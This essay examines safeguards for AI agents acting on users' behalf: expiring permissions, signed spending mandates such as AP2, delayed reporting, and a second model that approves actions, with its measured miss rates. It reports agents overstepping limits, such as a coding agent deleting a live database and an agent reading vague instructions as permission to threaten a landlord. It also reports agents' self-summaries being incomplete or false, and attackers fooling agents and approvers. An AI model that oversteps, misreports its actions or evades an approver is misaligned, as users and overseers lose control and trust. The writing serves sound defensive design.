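Limits on what an agent can access, such as certain folders or websites, were the most common safeguard among the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined. Sixteen had them, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. The limits tend to loosen over time, because each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and none of the products had a systematic way to narrow it again. In July 2025, the coding agent Replit deleted a company's live database, which Wang and colleagues link to settings that gave the agent far more access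 than the task needed.

One remedy would be for permissions to expire. A user who allowed her agent to email a plumber in March probably doesn't need it to have that permission in December.

*Mandato* (2026) proposes a stricter format, in which the user digitally signs a list of what the agent may do. Each entry names a tool, sets conditions on its use, and marks the action as automatic, subject to confirmation or forbidden. It can also include a quota, such as a limit on total spending. The tenant's list might look like this.

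| Action | Setting | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft email | Automatic | None |
| Accept a repair appointment | Automatic | Weekdays after 5 p.m. |
| Pay household bills | Automatic | Three named companies, up to €150 a month in total |
| Email the landlord | Confirm | No attachments |
| End the lease | Forbidden | |

The monthly total matters because a limit of €50 per payment would still allow twenty payments of €49. With both limits, the agent could make only three.

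*Mandato* keeps the conditions simple so that software can check them quickly and explain each decision in one line. Conditions this simple can't detect a threat, so the tenant still needs to be asked about the letter.

### Signed spending limits

Payments fit this approach better than letters do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version released in April 2026 extended the rules to purchases that an agent makes while its user is away.

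AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to authorise a purchase. The user can approve the exact basket and payment, or sign limits in advance and let the agent buy within them.

1. The agent drafts the limits, such as a budget and the cards it may use.
2. A separate screen, which may not run on a language model, shows them to the user and gets her approval.
3. The agent later puts together a purchase and signs it with its own digital key.
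4. The shop and the payment provider each check the purchase against the limits, using ordinary code.

The signed limits name the agent's key, so another agent can't use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. Aviv and colleagues add that an agent can use them for more than one purchase only if the limits allow it and the total stays within budget.

This is a gate, like the hard limits at a bank. But the agent writes the limits that the user signs, so the request to sign is itself a confirmation prompt, and she may click through it. The advantage is that she has to read carefully only once per task.

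Even with the right limits, the agent can also make a poor purchase. If she authorises up to €300 for a flight to Lisbon, it can book a €299 flight that lands at two in the morning. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that AP2 can authorise spending but can't verify how well the agent did the job. Aviv and colleagues found that if someone manipulates what the agent reads beforehand, a purchase can have a valid signature and still not be what the user intended. They had to build their own test system because no complete public one existed yet.

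Card companies have similar plans. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Mastercard launched a virtual card for agents in September 2026. Cardholders can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain shops or require approval before checkout. Mastercard also keeps a record of what the cardholder authorised, which it expects to help settle disputes. When Fortune asked who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions, the company pointed to that record but didn't name anyone.

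EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is working on a way for the companies involved in a payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). AP2 likewise produces signed records but leaves others to handle disputes. Such records could settle an argument about what the user approved, but not about who pays when the agent stayed within the limits and bought the wrong thing.

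In a survey that Sataua describes, only 7% of people in the US and UK who buy fashion items would let an AI assistant make purchases under preset conditions without their approval. The payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned the survey. People may enjoy choosing fashion items, so they might be more willing to let an assistant buy routine goods such as printer paper.

### Waiting, or reporting afterwards

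A delay takes none of the user's time if the action was fine and she ignores the notice, but she will miss some notices that matter. If she sees 60% of notices in time (an invented figure) and then catches wrong actions at the same rate as with the ledger, she'll stop about 45% of all wrong actions, the same share that people caught with the conventional prompt.

The notices she misses will often arrive at night or during meetings, when an agent is most useful. A better delay would depend on when she is next likely to look. An agent that finishes a reply about the rent at two in the morning could hold it until ten with almost no harm. If concert tickets will sell out by nine, she would have to decide beforehand whether the agent may buy them without asking her.

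An agent can act first and report afterward when the user can still fix any mistake after reading the report, as with a calendar entry or a returnable purchase. The report should come from the software's log, because agents' own summaries leave out most of what they did and are sometimes false.

Reports also help the user check whether she is letting the agent take the right actions without asking. In the earlier example, one of the 180 actions it takes without asking each month is wrong. If she reviews ten of them at random every month, she has only about an even chance of seeing a wrong one in a year, and she may not recognise it. She would do better to review the kinds of action that could do her the most harm.

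### Letting a second model approve

The remaining option is to have another AI model answer the approval prompts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers this as "auto mode". Reading files and editing the user's own project need no approval. A second model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, before they take effect. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

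The approving model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and hides the files and web pages the agent has read in case they contain planted instructions. When a user switches to auto mode, the software drops any "always allow" permission that would let the agent run almost any command, because those commands would otherwise never reach the approving model. Narrow permissions stay in place.

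Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. It blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. The quick judgement alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

If these rates applied to the 200 actions in the earlier example, the approver would let through 0.7 of the four wrong ones, block about one good action and take none of the user's time. These figures aren't really comparable with the table's, although they look better than every row. The rates come from programming. The 17% also represents only about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 were cases that an employee had refused or someone flagged later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may also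 be harder for a model to detect.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't mention overwriting its history, and approving an action once doesn't approve it permanently. A model could easily make the same mistake with the rent letter, by reading a tenant's instruction to "do whatever it takes to get this reduced" as permission to threaten that the tenant will move out.

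Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

It's also debatable who has control here. Users no longer judge each action themselves, so they don't have real control over it. They can still choose which places the approver trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. But Anthropic wrote the instructions for deciding what counts as the user's permission, along with more than twenty default rules on what to block. For users who never change the settings, the company decides most of what the agent may do in their name. They may be safer and happy with this, but they are relying on the company's judgment more than their own.

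Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't replace the user here, because her instructions are often vague, the model doesn't know her circumstances, and an attacker who can fool the agent may also fool the approver. They found no product that checked actions against the user's intent in this way as of April 2026, though auto mode comes close. Hiding what the agent has read from the approver partly addresses the risk of attacks, but it doesn't supply missing facts. If the tenant never wrote that she wants to stay, the approver has nothing to compare the threat with.

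The user could decide only the cases that the software can't settle. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, and they suggest sending these cases to the user with a note of what is missing. Blocking every unknown instead can stop legitimate tasks. When they removed some of the records, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77%.

At the rates in their main test, if 20 of 1,000 actions were bad, the user would get about 17 prompts, one for a bad action and the rest false alarms. That is few enough for her to read each one properly. The monitor would also miss one bad action and wrongly block about 40 good ones.

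In auto mode, when the approver blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This catches an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, but sending a threatening letter takes only one action. If the approver wrongly allowed it, the tenant would have no chance to object before the letter went out.
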